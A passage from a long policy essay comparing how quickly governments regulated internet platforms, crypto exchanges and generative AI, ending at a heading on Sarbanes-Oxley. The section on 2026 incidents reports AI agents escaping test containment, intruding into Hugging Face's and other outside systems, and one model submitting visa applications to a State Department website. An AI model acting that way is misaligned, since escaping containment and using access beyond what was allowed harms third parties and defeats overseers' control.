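In the early 1990s American judges compared online services to bookshops or newspapers. A bookshop is normally liable for a libel in a book only if it had reason to know about the libel, but a newspaper is responsible for what it prints. In 1991 a federal judge treated CompuServe, which did not review the messages in its forums, like a bookshop. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy like a newspaper because Prodigy removed offensive messages. A company could therefore increase its legal risk by moderating users' messages.

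Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to remove this penalty, and it became law on 8 February 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, as the section is titled in the U.S. Code, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information someone else provides. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The Supreme Court struck down much of the rest of the Act in 1997, but the challengers had not contested Section 230, according to Ballotpedia's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996*.

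A prank on the online service AOL led to the ruling that made the protection so broad. On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, somebody posted an advertisement for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack, telling buyers to call "Ken" at Kenneth Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran, who needed the number for his business, complained to AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the message. More advertisements followed, and by 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL, arguing that it had to act once it knew about the hoax.

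In *Zeran v. America Online, Inc*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) ruled for AOL, holding that Section 230 barred such claims even if the company had received a complaint. He reasoned that if every complaint could lead to a lawsuit, services would have a strong incentive to delete messages whether or not they were libelous. The person who posted the advertisements was still liable, but Zeran did not know who that was.

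Critics think the court went beyond both the statute and its legislative history, as FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues. In their view, Congress had said only that a service was not a publisher, so it could still be liable as a distributor, like a bookshop that keeps selling a book after learning it is libelous. Other courts mostly followed *Zeran*, and American platforms had no general duty to respond to complaints.

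Section 230 also bars liability under inconsistent state law, which left states much less room to act than they had with railroads and securities, where they acted years before Congress did. The protection never covered federal crimes or intellectual property. For copyright, Congress passed a separate law in 1998 under which a host can lose its protection by ignoring a notice of infringement.

### Was the immunity worth its cost?

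Supporters of Section 230 first point to the volume of posts. Suppose a forum gets a million posts a day and one in 10,000 draws a legal complaint. If a lawyer needs an hour to assess each of those 100 complaints, the forum needs about a dozen full-time lawyers. It would be cheaper to delete every post that draws a complaint, but then a restaurant could remove a bad review by calling it libel.

In *section 230*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon argue that the law's main benefit is that it lets courts dismiss baseless cases at the earliest stage. Without early dismissal, a small site might win at trial and still go bankrupt paying its lawyers.

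Congress narrowed the protection in April 2018 by making an exception for sites that facilitate sex trafficking. Craigslist had closed its American personal ads within days of the Senate vote, although most of them were lawful. Federal auditors reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the criminal offense created by the same law only once. Prosecutors had already seized Backpage, the best-known target, under older laws.

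This supports the case for immunity, but one exception is too little evidence to judge whether thirty years of it were worthwhile. The success of American platforms is weak evidence too, since they also had a huge home market and plenty of venture capital. Immunity was probably justified in 1996, when the internet was small and a few lawsuits might have closed many young forums. The argument is weaker for companies with billions of users, and it mainly counts against lawsuits over individual posts. A regulator can require a working complaints system without making the company liable for every libel.

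Early dismissals also meant that plaintiffs rarely reached the stage at which a company must hand over internal records, so the public learned less about what platforms knew. Facebook's research on how Instagram affected teenagers came out in 2021 because a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied it. In 1933, by contrast, Ferdinand Pecora could subpoena the banks' records.

### American platforms in late 2026

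Congress has added one narrow duty. A May 2025 law gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent, and the Federal Trade Commission has been able to enforce this since May 2026. No federal agency has general authority over how platforms deal with harmful content. A bill introduced in September 2026 would require platforms to verify advertisers and let scam victims sue. It had two supporters in the House and was still in committee on 29 October, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Can Congress do something to stop online scams?*.

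Judges have changed the law more than Congress has, especially on whether Section 230 covers a platform's own recommendations. Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* describes a split among the appeals courts. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that TikTok could be liable for what its algorithm promoted to users. The Fourth Circuit protected Facebook from a claim that its recommendations had helped radicalize a mass shooter, and called any limit on Section 230 "a question for Congress, not for judges". A New Mexico judge ruled in August 2026 that Section 230 does not protect product design, algorithms or features meant to keep users engaged, according to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*.

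That same month the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. A platform that fails to get a case dismissed may now have to go through evidence-gathering and a trial before it can appeal. Masnick and Beadon think this removes the most important part of the law. MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reports that Meta has asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that let the state pursue claims of addictive design.

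Lawsuits are therefore beginning to check platforms before regulators do. They work slowly and unevenly, as they did against the trusts, because a company's duties depend on which court hears the case.

### Europe: from an exemption to the Digital Services Act

The EU's e-commerce directive of June 2000 also protected companies that host other people's material, but only if they did not know it was illegal or removed it promptly once they did. Under this rule, AOL would have risked losing its protection after Zeran's first call. The directive also banned governments from making hosts monitor everything, and it left most regulation of a company to the country where it was based, which for many American platforms was Ireland.

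Germany first relied on voluntary promises. In 2015 Facebook, Google and Twitter agreed to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. In a government-funded test in early 2017, YouTube removed 90% of the criminal posts that ordinary users reported, Facebook removed 39% and Twitter 1%. Parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act that June. From January 2018, large networks had to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within a week, or face fines of up to €50 million. In the best-known case, Germany fined Facebook €2 million in July 2019 for underreporting complaints, not for leaving a particular post up.

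No single country had clear authority over a platform's whole business, so national laws had the same problem as state railroad laws. In November 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not impose similar general duties on platforms based in other member countries.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Digital Services Act on 15 December 2020, partly to prevent a patchwork of national laws. The European Parliament and the member governments agreed on the main terms in April 2022. The Act was signed on 19 October 2022 and entered into force on 16 November.

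The EU's Digital Services Act kept the e-Commerce Directive's conditional exemption from liability for users' content but added new duties. A platform must make it easy to report illegal content, explain why it removed a post, and let the user appeal. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their systems create, reduce them, and pay for independent audits. The Commission named the first 19 of these services in April 2023, and their duties began four months later. The Act applied to all other platforms from 17 February 2024. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover (Dumitrescu, *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover*).

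The Commission issued its first fine in December 2025, ordering X, formerly Twitter, to pay €120 million two years after opening its case. It fined Temu, an online marketplace, €200 million in May 2026. In July it fined AliExpress, another marketplace, €550 million, the largest penalty so far, for failing to stop sales of counterfeit and unsafe goods (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). By late 2026 the Commission had preliminarily found breaches in 20 instances but fined only these three companies, according to *Soziale Medien*, a report in the German newspaper inSüdthüringen. Critics call the Commission hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that improving services matters more to it than imposing fines.

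One case against Meta shows how long users can wait for a binding duty to help them. The European Commission opened proceedings in April 2024, published preliminary findings in October 2025 and made Meta's promises binding on 30 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Reporting illegal content used to take between 11 and 20 clicks, and Meta must now cut this to two. It has four months to comply, which puts the deadline almost three years after the case began. Other parts of the investigation continue, and the Commission has since accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, according to its announcement *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*.

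A fine does not always end the problem, either. Temu had to submit a plan for assessing its risks properly, which the Commission accepted in October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*. In November the Commission issued a second preliminary finding, that Temu's safeguards were inadequate. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu penalized individual stores, so a trader who lost one could keep selling unsafe products through others.

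### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain had tried to act sooner. In April 2017 Parliament passed a law that included age checks for pornography sites, but the government never brought the checks into force and abandoned them in October 2019. The government published a broader plan, the *Online Harms* white paper, in April 2019, but the resulting bill did not reach Parliament until March 2022. Ministers dropped its most disputed part, duties concerning content that was legal but harmful to adults, after critics warned that it would lead platforms to suppress lawful speech. The prime minister had changed three times since the white paper when the Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023.

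Ofcom, the existing communications regulator, then had to write detailed codes. The first duties, on illegal content, came into force in March 2025 and cover more than 100,000 companies, according to Ofcom's *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance*. The duty to protect children, which includes age checks for pornography, followed in July. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures*.

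In October 2025, Ofcom issued its first fine under the Act, £20,000 against the message board 4chan for ignoring a request for information. A year later it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million, but had collected only £135,000. These figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. Most of the fined providers were small and based overseas, often without British assets that a court could seize. Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site's income or block it in Britain, but not merely because the owner has refused to pay a fine. Griffiths suggested that Parliament change this.

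Unpaid fines make the law look weaker than it is. When Ofcom fined the owner of a pornography site £730,000 in September, it announced that the site had introduced age checks (Ofcom, 2026). In October Ofcom's chief executive told members of Parliament that, of nine companies with unpaid fines, two had introduced age checks and four had blocked British users, according to LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*. The other three companies' services were still available without the required safeguards. A case against one of the largest platforms, which have British assets but can also afford to fight it, will be a harder test of the law. The government plans to ban children under 16 from social media from spring 2027, as Mondaq's *UK Online Safety Update* reports.

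### Mt. Gox and the first crypto licenses

Crypto exchanges, which began to appear in 2010, are companies through which customers buy and sell digital currencies such as bitcoin. Unlike a stock exchange, a crypto exchange usually both matches trades and holds its customers' assets. A customer who sees ten bitcoins in her account often has only the exchange's promise to deliver them. If an exchange owes customers 1,000 bitcoins but holds only 800, nobody may notice until customers try to withdraw more than it has.

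Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that at its peak handled about 70% of the world's bitcoin trading, halted withdrawals in February 2014 and filed for bankruptcy protection that month. It reported about 850,000 bitcoins missing, worth nearly half a billion dollars, though it later found 200,000 of them. Creditors did not begin to receive bitcoins until 2024.

Crypto exchanges had no special legal immunity, and governments mostly applied existing rules to them, starting with those on money laundering. The U.S. Treasury announced in March 2013 that exchanges had to register as money transmitters and report suspicious transactions. These duties could help police trace criminals, but they did not require exchanges to keep customers' coins safe.

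New York's financial regulator went further in June 2015 by requiring a license for virtual currency businesses. License holders had to keep enough assets to cover what they owed customers, maintain capital and meet security standards. The regulator had begun its inquiry in August 2013 and held hearings just before Mt. Gox failed. Because it could use its existing authority, it did not have to wait for a new statute. Several companies, including the exchange Kraken, stopped serving New Yorkers because they considered the rules too burdensome.

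Japan's law was a more direct response to Mt. Gox. Parliament amended the Payment Services Act in May 2016, 27 months after the failure, and the law took effect in April 2017. Exchanges had to register and keep customers' assets separate from their own. But companies already in business could keep operating while the regulator considered their applications. One of them, Coincheck, lost more than $500 million in customers' cryptocurrency to hackers in January 2018. Japan then tightened the rules, requiring exchanges to keep nearly all customers' assets offline.

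The American exchange FTX failed in November 2022 after using billions of dollars of its customers' money to support an affiliated trading firm. Customers of its Japanese subsidiary could withdraw their assets from February 2023, because Japanese law had required the subsidiary to keep them separate from its own. Most other customers waited until 2025 for their first payments.

### MiCA came before FTX

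The EU negotiated its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) before FTX collapsed, so the regulation was not a response to the collapse, though people often describe it as one. The Commission proposed MiCA on 24 September 2020. Negotiators for the parliament and the member governments agreed on its content on 30 June 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022.

Facebook's Libra project made a planned EU crypto reform urgent and gave it a specific target. In January 2019, EU financial regulators warned that much of the crypto market fell outside existing law. That June, Facebook announced Libra, a stablecoin, which is a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. Facebook had more than two billion users, and European governments feared that a private currency could weaken their control over money. In December they declared that no such global currency should operate in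 the EU until they had dealt with its risks.

Facebook's project never launched, but MiCA still contains rules written for something like it. For example, the issuer of a stablecoin tied to a foreign currency has to stop issuing more if people use the coin for over a million payments a day, worth more than €200 million in total.

A different crash may have helped the negotiators finish. The stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed in May 2022, seven weeks before they agreed, and wiped out tens of billions of dollars in investments. The proposal was already 20 months old by then, so the collapse could at most have affected the last details and the date of the agreement.

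FTX's collapse did make MiCA easier to defend. Supporters could point to it when the European Parliament approved the regulation in April 2023, and MiCA bars exchanges from using customers' assets for themselves, which FTX had done. Outside the EU, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, cited the events of the previous year when it strengthened its recommendations on customers' assets and conflicts of interest in July 2023.

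MiCA's rules for stablecoins applied from 30 June 2024 and its rules for exchanges from 30 December 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *MiCA's Transition Period Is Over; What It Means for European Crypto Users*. Companies already operating under national rules, which often required little more than anti-money-laundering registration, could continue without a MiCA license until 1 July 2026 at the latest. Crypto Valley Journal's *Six Swiss crypto service providers secure MiCA authorization* notes that Germany and Austria ended this transition period at the end of 2025, while France and Malta allowed the full period.

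After the deadline, a company still waiting for an answer to its application had to stop normal business, according to Mondaq's *MiCA’s Transition Ends On 1 July 2026*. The National Law Review's *MiCAR Transitional Period for Crypto-Asset Service Providers Expires* reports that exchanges without a license could no longer accept new EU customers and had to help existing ones sell or transfer their assets. Delay now cost these companies money, whereas under the Digital Services Act Meta could keep running its cumbersome complaints system while the Commission investigated.

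Around the deadline, the EU register listed about 244 licensed companies. About 210 of them had converted an earlier registration, out of more than 1,200 such registrations. The share of companies that closed may be smaller than the five sixths of registrations that were not converted, because a MiCA license covers the whole EU, so one company could replace several national registrations with a single license. Some registered companies may also never have done much business. The law exempts foreign exchanges when they serve EU customers who approach them entirely on their own initiative, but Mondaq's *EU Crypto Regime* reports that regulators interpret this exception very narrowly.

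### The United States after FTX

FTX's failure set back a Senate bill that would have put much of the crypto market under the CFTC. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had lobbied for the bill, which died soon after the company collapsed. In June 2023, the SEC sued two large exchanges, Binance and Coinbase, for operating without registering. It dropped both cases in 2025, after the change of administration.

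Congress passed its first major crypto law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. The law takes effect by January 2027 and requires stablecoin issuers to hold safe assets worth at least as much as the coins. It does not set general rules for crypto exchanges.

The CLARITY Act would have done that by dividing oversight of the market between the SEC and the CFTC. The House passed it in July 2025 (Gugel and O'Connell, 2026, *What Comes Next For Digital Asset Regs After Clarity Act Flop*). On 15 September 2026, the Senate voted 50 to 49 to advance it, short of the 60 votes needed. The National Law Review's *Senate Fails to Advance CLARITY Act* describes it as effectively dead in the near term. Both agencies plan to continue with rules under their existing authority.

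The crypto industry wanted the Clarity Act. It had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on politics, according to Hindustan Times' *Did the Clarity Act pass today?*, but Democrats objected to President Donald Trump's own crypto businesses, and small banks feared that rewards on stablecoins would draw away their deposits. As with radio in the 1920s, the industry's support did not get a law passed quickly.

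### Years of deciding and years of phase-in

The EU's laws followed a different timetable from the American laws passed after financial crises. In the table, "deciding" is the time from the government's formal proposal to signature, except for the Online Safety Act, where it starts with the white paper. The later columns show time since signature.

| Law | Deciding | First duties | Later duties |
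|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Act, 1933 | 2 months | 2 months | |
| Dodd-Frank Act, swap rules | 13 months | 29 months (large dealers register) | 32 months (mandatory clearing begins) |
| Digital Services Act | 22 months | 10 months (largest platforms) | 16 months (all others) |
| MiCA | 32 months | 13 months (stablecoins) | 19 months (exchanges), up to 37 for existing firms |
| Online Safety Act | 54 months | 17 months (illegal content) | 21 months (child safety) |

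Legislators passed the crisis laws faster, but the swap rules took longer to take effect than the Digital Services Act did. Most of Dodd-Frank had to wait for regulators to finish their rules, while the EU put the starting dates in the laws themselves, as it also did in its AI Act. Regulators still had to write technical standards, but companies could not count on an unfinished rule to postpone their main duties.

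The deciding column makes Europe look faster than it was, because it counts time only from the Commission's proposal. The Commission had brokered voluntary principles for protecting children on social networks in February 2009, almost twelve years before it proposed the Digital Services Act.

The EU was able to act without waiting for a crash for several reasons. The Commission normally has the sole right to propose EU laws, and it plans them years ahead. When member countries pass conflicting rules, the Commission has a reason to propose a single law to replace them, which many companies also prefer. The largest platforms were also mostly American and had fewer political allies in Europe, much like the out-of-state stock promoters whom Kansas regulated in 1911.

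### The four dates for platforms and crypto exchanges

| | EU platforms | UK platforms | EU crypto exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of wide use | August 2008 | August 2008 | Late 2017 |
| First official notice | February 2009 | March 2008 | December 2013 |
| Enactment | October 2022 | October 2023 | May 2023 |
| Effective powers | August 2023 | March 2025 | December 2024 |
| Total lag | 15 years | 16 years 7 months | About 7 years |

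The mass use of internet platforms can be dated to August 2008, when Facebook passed 100 million users, though an earlier date would be reasonable because AOL already had millions of subscribers in the mid-1990s. In Britain, official notice of the risks came in the Byron Review, a government-commissioned report on the dangers children face online. A price boom brought millions of small investors to crypto exchanges in 2017, four years after the European Banking Authority warned that exchanges could fail and leave customers with nothing.

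For EU platforms, the decision lag was 13 years and eight months and the implementation lag was ten months. For British platforms, the lags were 15 years and seven months and 17 months, and for EU crypto exchanges they were nine and a half years and 19 months. The crypto total is short partly because the recognition lag was negative. Counting from the first exchanges in 2010 would double the total to more than 14 years. The lag lasted another 18 months for companies that used the whole transition period.

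The United States has no fourth date for either industry. No federal body can set general safety duties for internet platforms, more than 18 years after Facebook reached 100 million users, and Congress has not passed a comprehensive law for crypto exchanges.

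## Generative AI: how fast legislatures have acted

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. China had binding rules for generative AI services less than nine months later, and the European Union could fine their providers after 44 months. The EU took 15 years to gain that power over internet platforms. As of December 2026, the United States has no general federal law on AI, although several states have passed their own.

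Generative AI systems produce text, pictures, sound or computer code in response to instructions. Most run on a general-purpose model, which one company trains on a large amount of data and others can build into products as different as a tutoring program and a hiring tool. The table shows only when the main legal duties begin, so it leaves out bills and voluntary promises.

| Law | Starts | Months after ChatGPT's release |
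|---|---|---|
| China, interim measures on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | 8½ |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 32 |
| California, law on the largest models | 1 January 2026 | 37 |
| Illinois, law on AI in employment | 1 January 2026 | 37 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | 38 |
| EU AI Act, power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 44 |
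| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 49 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | 60 and 68 |

### China's early rules

China's internet regulator issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated content, on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, treats them as an example of rapid obsolescence because the regulator had to write new rules within a year. It adopted these interim measures in May 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Calling the 2022 rules obsolete is too strong, since they already required labels on text from programs that imitate human conversation. The interim measures added duties concerning training data and made companies responsible for what their services generate.

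A Chinese company also needs a security assessment before it opens a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The search company Baidu opened its chatbot to the general public on 31 August 2023, two weeks after the measures took effect. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China. On a strict reading, China therefore had almost no regulatory lag, much as Britain had almost none when commercial flying began in 1919.

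The Chinese regulator and other government agencies issued the measures under existing laws on cybersecurity and data, without a vote in the legislature. Italy's data protection authority also used existing law, and acted even sooner. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the service was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. But the authority could only deal with matters such as personal data and children's access, whereas the Chinese measures cover the service as a whole.

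### How the EU changed an unfinished bill

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, set strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and required chatbots to tell people they were talking to a machine.

Reuel and Undheim (2024) explain in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* that general-purpose models did not fit this scheme, because a model has no single use and may do no direct harm until somebody builds a product with it. If one company trained a model and another turned it into a tool for screening job applicants, the original draft put the high-risk duties on the second company, though only the first would know what data the model was trained on.

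EU governments had begun drafting a clause on general-purpose AI for the AI Act before ChatGPT's release, and they adopted their version of the bill six days after it, on 6 December 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties directly on the companies that develop general-purpose models. Negotiators settled the main terms that December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

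Under the final text, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change this limit without a new law, contrary to Reuel and Undheim's claim that the Act has no way to update it. They also object that companies could train models to just below the limit.

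The late addition makes the EU's speed hard to measure. The Act entered into force 20 months after ChatGPT's release and 39 months after the Commission proposed it. The first figure makes the EU look too quick because it had already spent 19 months on the bill when ChatGPT came out, while the second makes it look too slow because the original text had so little on general-purpose models.

The timing was partly luck. According to Reuel and Undheim, the Act might have been largely ineffective for these models if they had taken off after it passed. The EU's crypto regulation took 32 months from proposal to signature. At that pace, a law on general-purpose models proposed the day after ChatGPT's release would have been signed in August 2025, more than a year after the AI Act.

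### Staggered starts and a postponement

The Act's first bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties for another year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

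The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The main reason was that the technical standards for how to comply were not ready.

Fixed starting dates kept the EU's platform law on schedule, but legislators can postpone such dates when preparation falls behind. The high-risk duties, which were the core of the 2021 AI Act proposal, will start more than six and a half years after it. The duties for general-purpose models already apply, although they were added after the proposal.

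### South Korea and the American states

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must label AI-generated content and take extra care with systems that could affect people's safety or rights. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

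California's governor vetoed a safety bill for the largest models in September 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later. Since 1 January 2026, that law has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, which can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

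Illinois has concentrated on particular uses of AI. It banned AI therapy in August 2025, and since January 2026 it has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

An industry group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Even an enacted law may never take effect. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, postponed its start to June 2026 and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before its original duties applied. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the new version relies on notices, and the privacy group EPIC complains that it drops important safety and testing requirements.

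### Federal law in December 2026

A few federal rules cover what people do with generative AI. The 2025 law on intimate images applies to AI-generated ones, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covered cloned voices. The general ban on deceptive business practices also applies to AI companies. But no federal statute sets safety duties for developers of general-purpose models. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states are legislating in the absence of a comprehensive federal law.

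In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required developers of the largest AI models to report on them to the federal government, including the results of safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Since then, the White House and some members of Congress have tried to limit state laws. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026).

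The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House on 23 July. It would require audits and incident reports from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements in three areas, including audits and incident reporting.

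Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, but her Republican co-sponsor has not yet agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January, and Trump could veto whatever it passes.

The number of federal documents on AI is a misleading measure of how much the government requires. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score how fully 684 of these documents covered 24 risks. The documents dated from January 2020 to January 2026 and included bills that had not passed. For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described countermeasures in detail. Only nine mentioned the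 risks of AI systems interacting with one another, and one of those went into detail. The collection leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, so a risk with little coverage may still be regulated.

Hung and colleagues also warn that several of the enacted documents took more than a year to pass. They give three examples: a research fellowship at the National Weather Service with AI as a possible topic (664 days), AI training for government purchasing staff (445 days), and efforts against human trafficking (435 days). None of the three regulates AI companies, so they are weak evidence of how long a law with strong industry opponents would take. The count also excludes bills that never passed.

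### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its models had also entered outside systems during tests. The response to these intrusions shows how governments act when they already have some AI rules.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
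|---|---|
| 9 July | The OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three intrusions by its models |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 30 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an investigation |
| 9 October | A White House task force declares incident reporting mandatory |
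| 14 October | The FTC demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 6 November | The EU's AI Office sends both companies more questions |
| 3 December | The accord's signatories set dates for audits and controls |

The voluntary accord came 82 days after the test. Its signatories promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it creates no legal requirement or penalty and puts no agency in charge of compliance. At the December meeting, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

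The task force called incident reporting a national security obligation after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted visa applications through a State Department website. Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026) notes that the task force named no penalty for companies that fail to report. The FTC can legally demand documents, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says its inquiry concerns possible violations of consumer protection law. That law may apply to a company that misled its customers about safety, but Congress did not write it to govern how developers contain a model during a test. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the task force is considering whether existing liability laws can be used against AI companies.

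The EU had a law written for general-purpose models, the AI Act, but its enforcement powers began 24 days after the test. It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but a Commission official argued that it applies once a model escapes a test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Some lawyers disagree, and by mid-October the Commission had found no violation, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported.

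Mandatory reporting has had mixed results. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, a reporting duty can't give regulators a full account unless companies must also monitor their agents more closely.

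Congress had passed no binding law in response by early December, but five months is too short to call that slow. Congress took six months to pass the 1966 car safety law after the General Motors scandal, and 22 months to pass new swap rules after AIG's rescue.

### Has AI regulation been unusually fast?

China and the EU have acted quickly by the measure used for earlier industries. The EU's 44 months is shorter than the 61 months it took to regulate American radio. Both also acted without waiting for a disaster. The United States is not yet slow by historical standards, since Congress would match its pace on radio if a federal body had effective powers over AI developers by the end of 2027.

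Most of the duties in force concern disclosure, which is the argument against calling this fast. A developer in California has to publish a safety plan and follow it, but the state does not decide how safe a model must be. The EU's rules go further for the largest models, whose developers must assess and reduce the risks. But the Commission has had its main powers for only four months and has not yet shown that it can use them against a large developer. It is still in a stronger position than the railroad commission of 1887, because it can impose a fine without asking a judge first.

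The starting date also matters more here than in most of the earlier cases, because the technology has changed so much since 2022. The first version of ChatGPT answered questions, while the systems that entered Hugging Face acted by themselves for days. Rules on labels and training data do little to regulate independent action. If acting independently is a new capability, the regulatory lag for it started well after ChatGPT's release, and the speed of the first chatbot rules is weak evidence of how long that lag will last.

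Governments were quick to regulate chatbots and to make large developers disclose more. They have not yet moved as quickly to control what AI agents do, and the postponed high-risk rules show that even an AI law passed early can be slow to bind companies.

### The four dates for generative AI

| | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of wide use | 30 November 2022 | 30 November 2022 | 30 November 2022 |
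| First official notice | 25 November 2022 | April 2021 | November 2023 |
| Enactment | May 2023 | June 2024 | September 2025 |
| Effective powers | August 2023 | August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Total lag | 8½ months | 44 months | 37 months |

Wide use is dated from ChatGPT's release. The service reached an estimated 100 million users about two months later, and counting from that point, as was done for Facebook in dating internet platforms, would shorten each total by two months. For California, first notice is dated from a state report on the risks of generative AI.

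The EU's recognition lag was minus 19 months, its decision lag almost 38 months and its implementation lag almost 26 months. Because the 2021 proposal said so little about general-purpose models, we could instead count the national governments' version of December 2022 as official notice. The recognition lag would then be close to zero and the decision lag 18 months, with the total unchanged.

California's recognition lag was almost 12 months, its decision lag 22 months and its implementation lag three months. The federal government has not reached the decision or implementation stage. Four years after ChatGPT's release, no federal agency can enforce general safety duties against the companies that develop generative AI models.

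## Institutions designed for the previous crisis

Regulation that arrives quickly can still be a poor fit for what comes next. The first rules for generative AI dealt mainly with chatbots, and within a few years companies were running agents that act on their own. Lawmakers tend to respond to the latest failure because it provides evidence, the public wants action, and reformers already have proposals written. The agency they create or strengthen has the powers to prevent that failure, but may need different ones to prevent the next. The EU's crypto regulation, for example, still contains limits aimed at Facebook's Libra, a currency that never launched.

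### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

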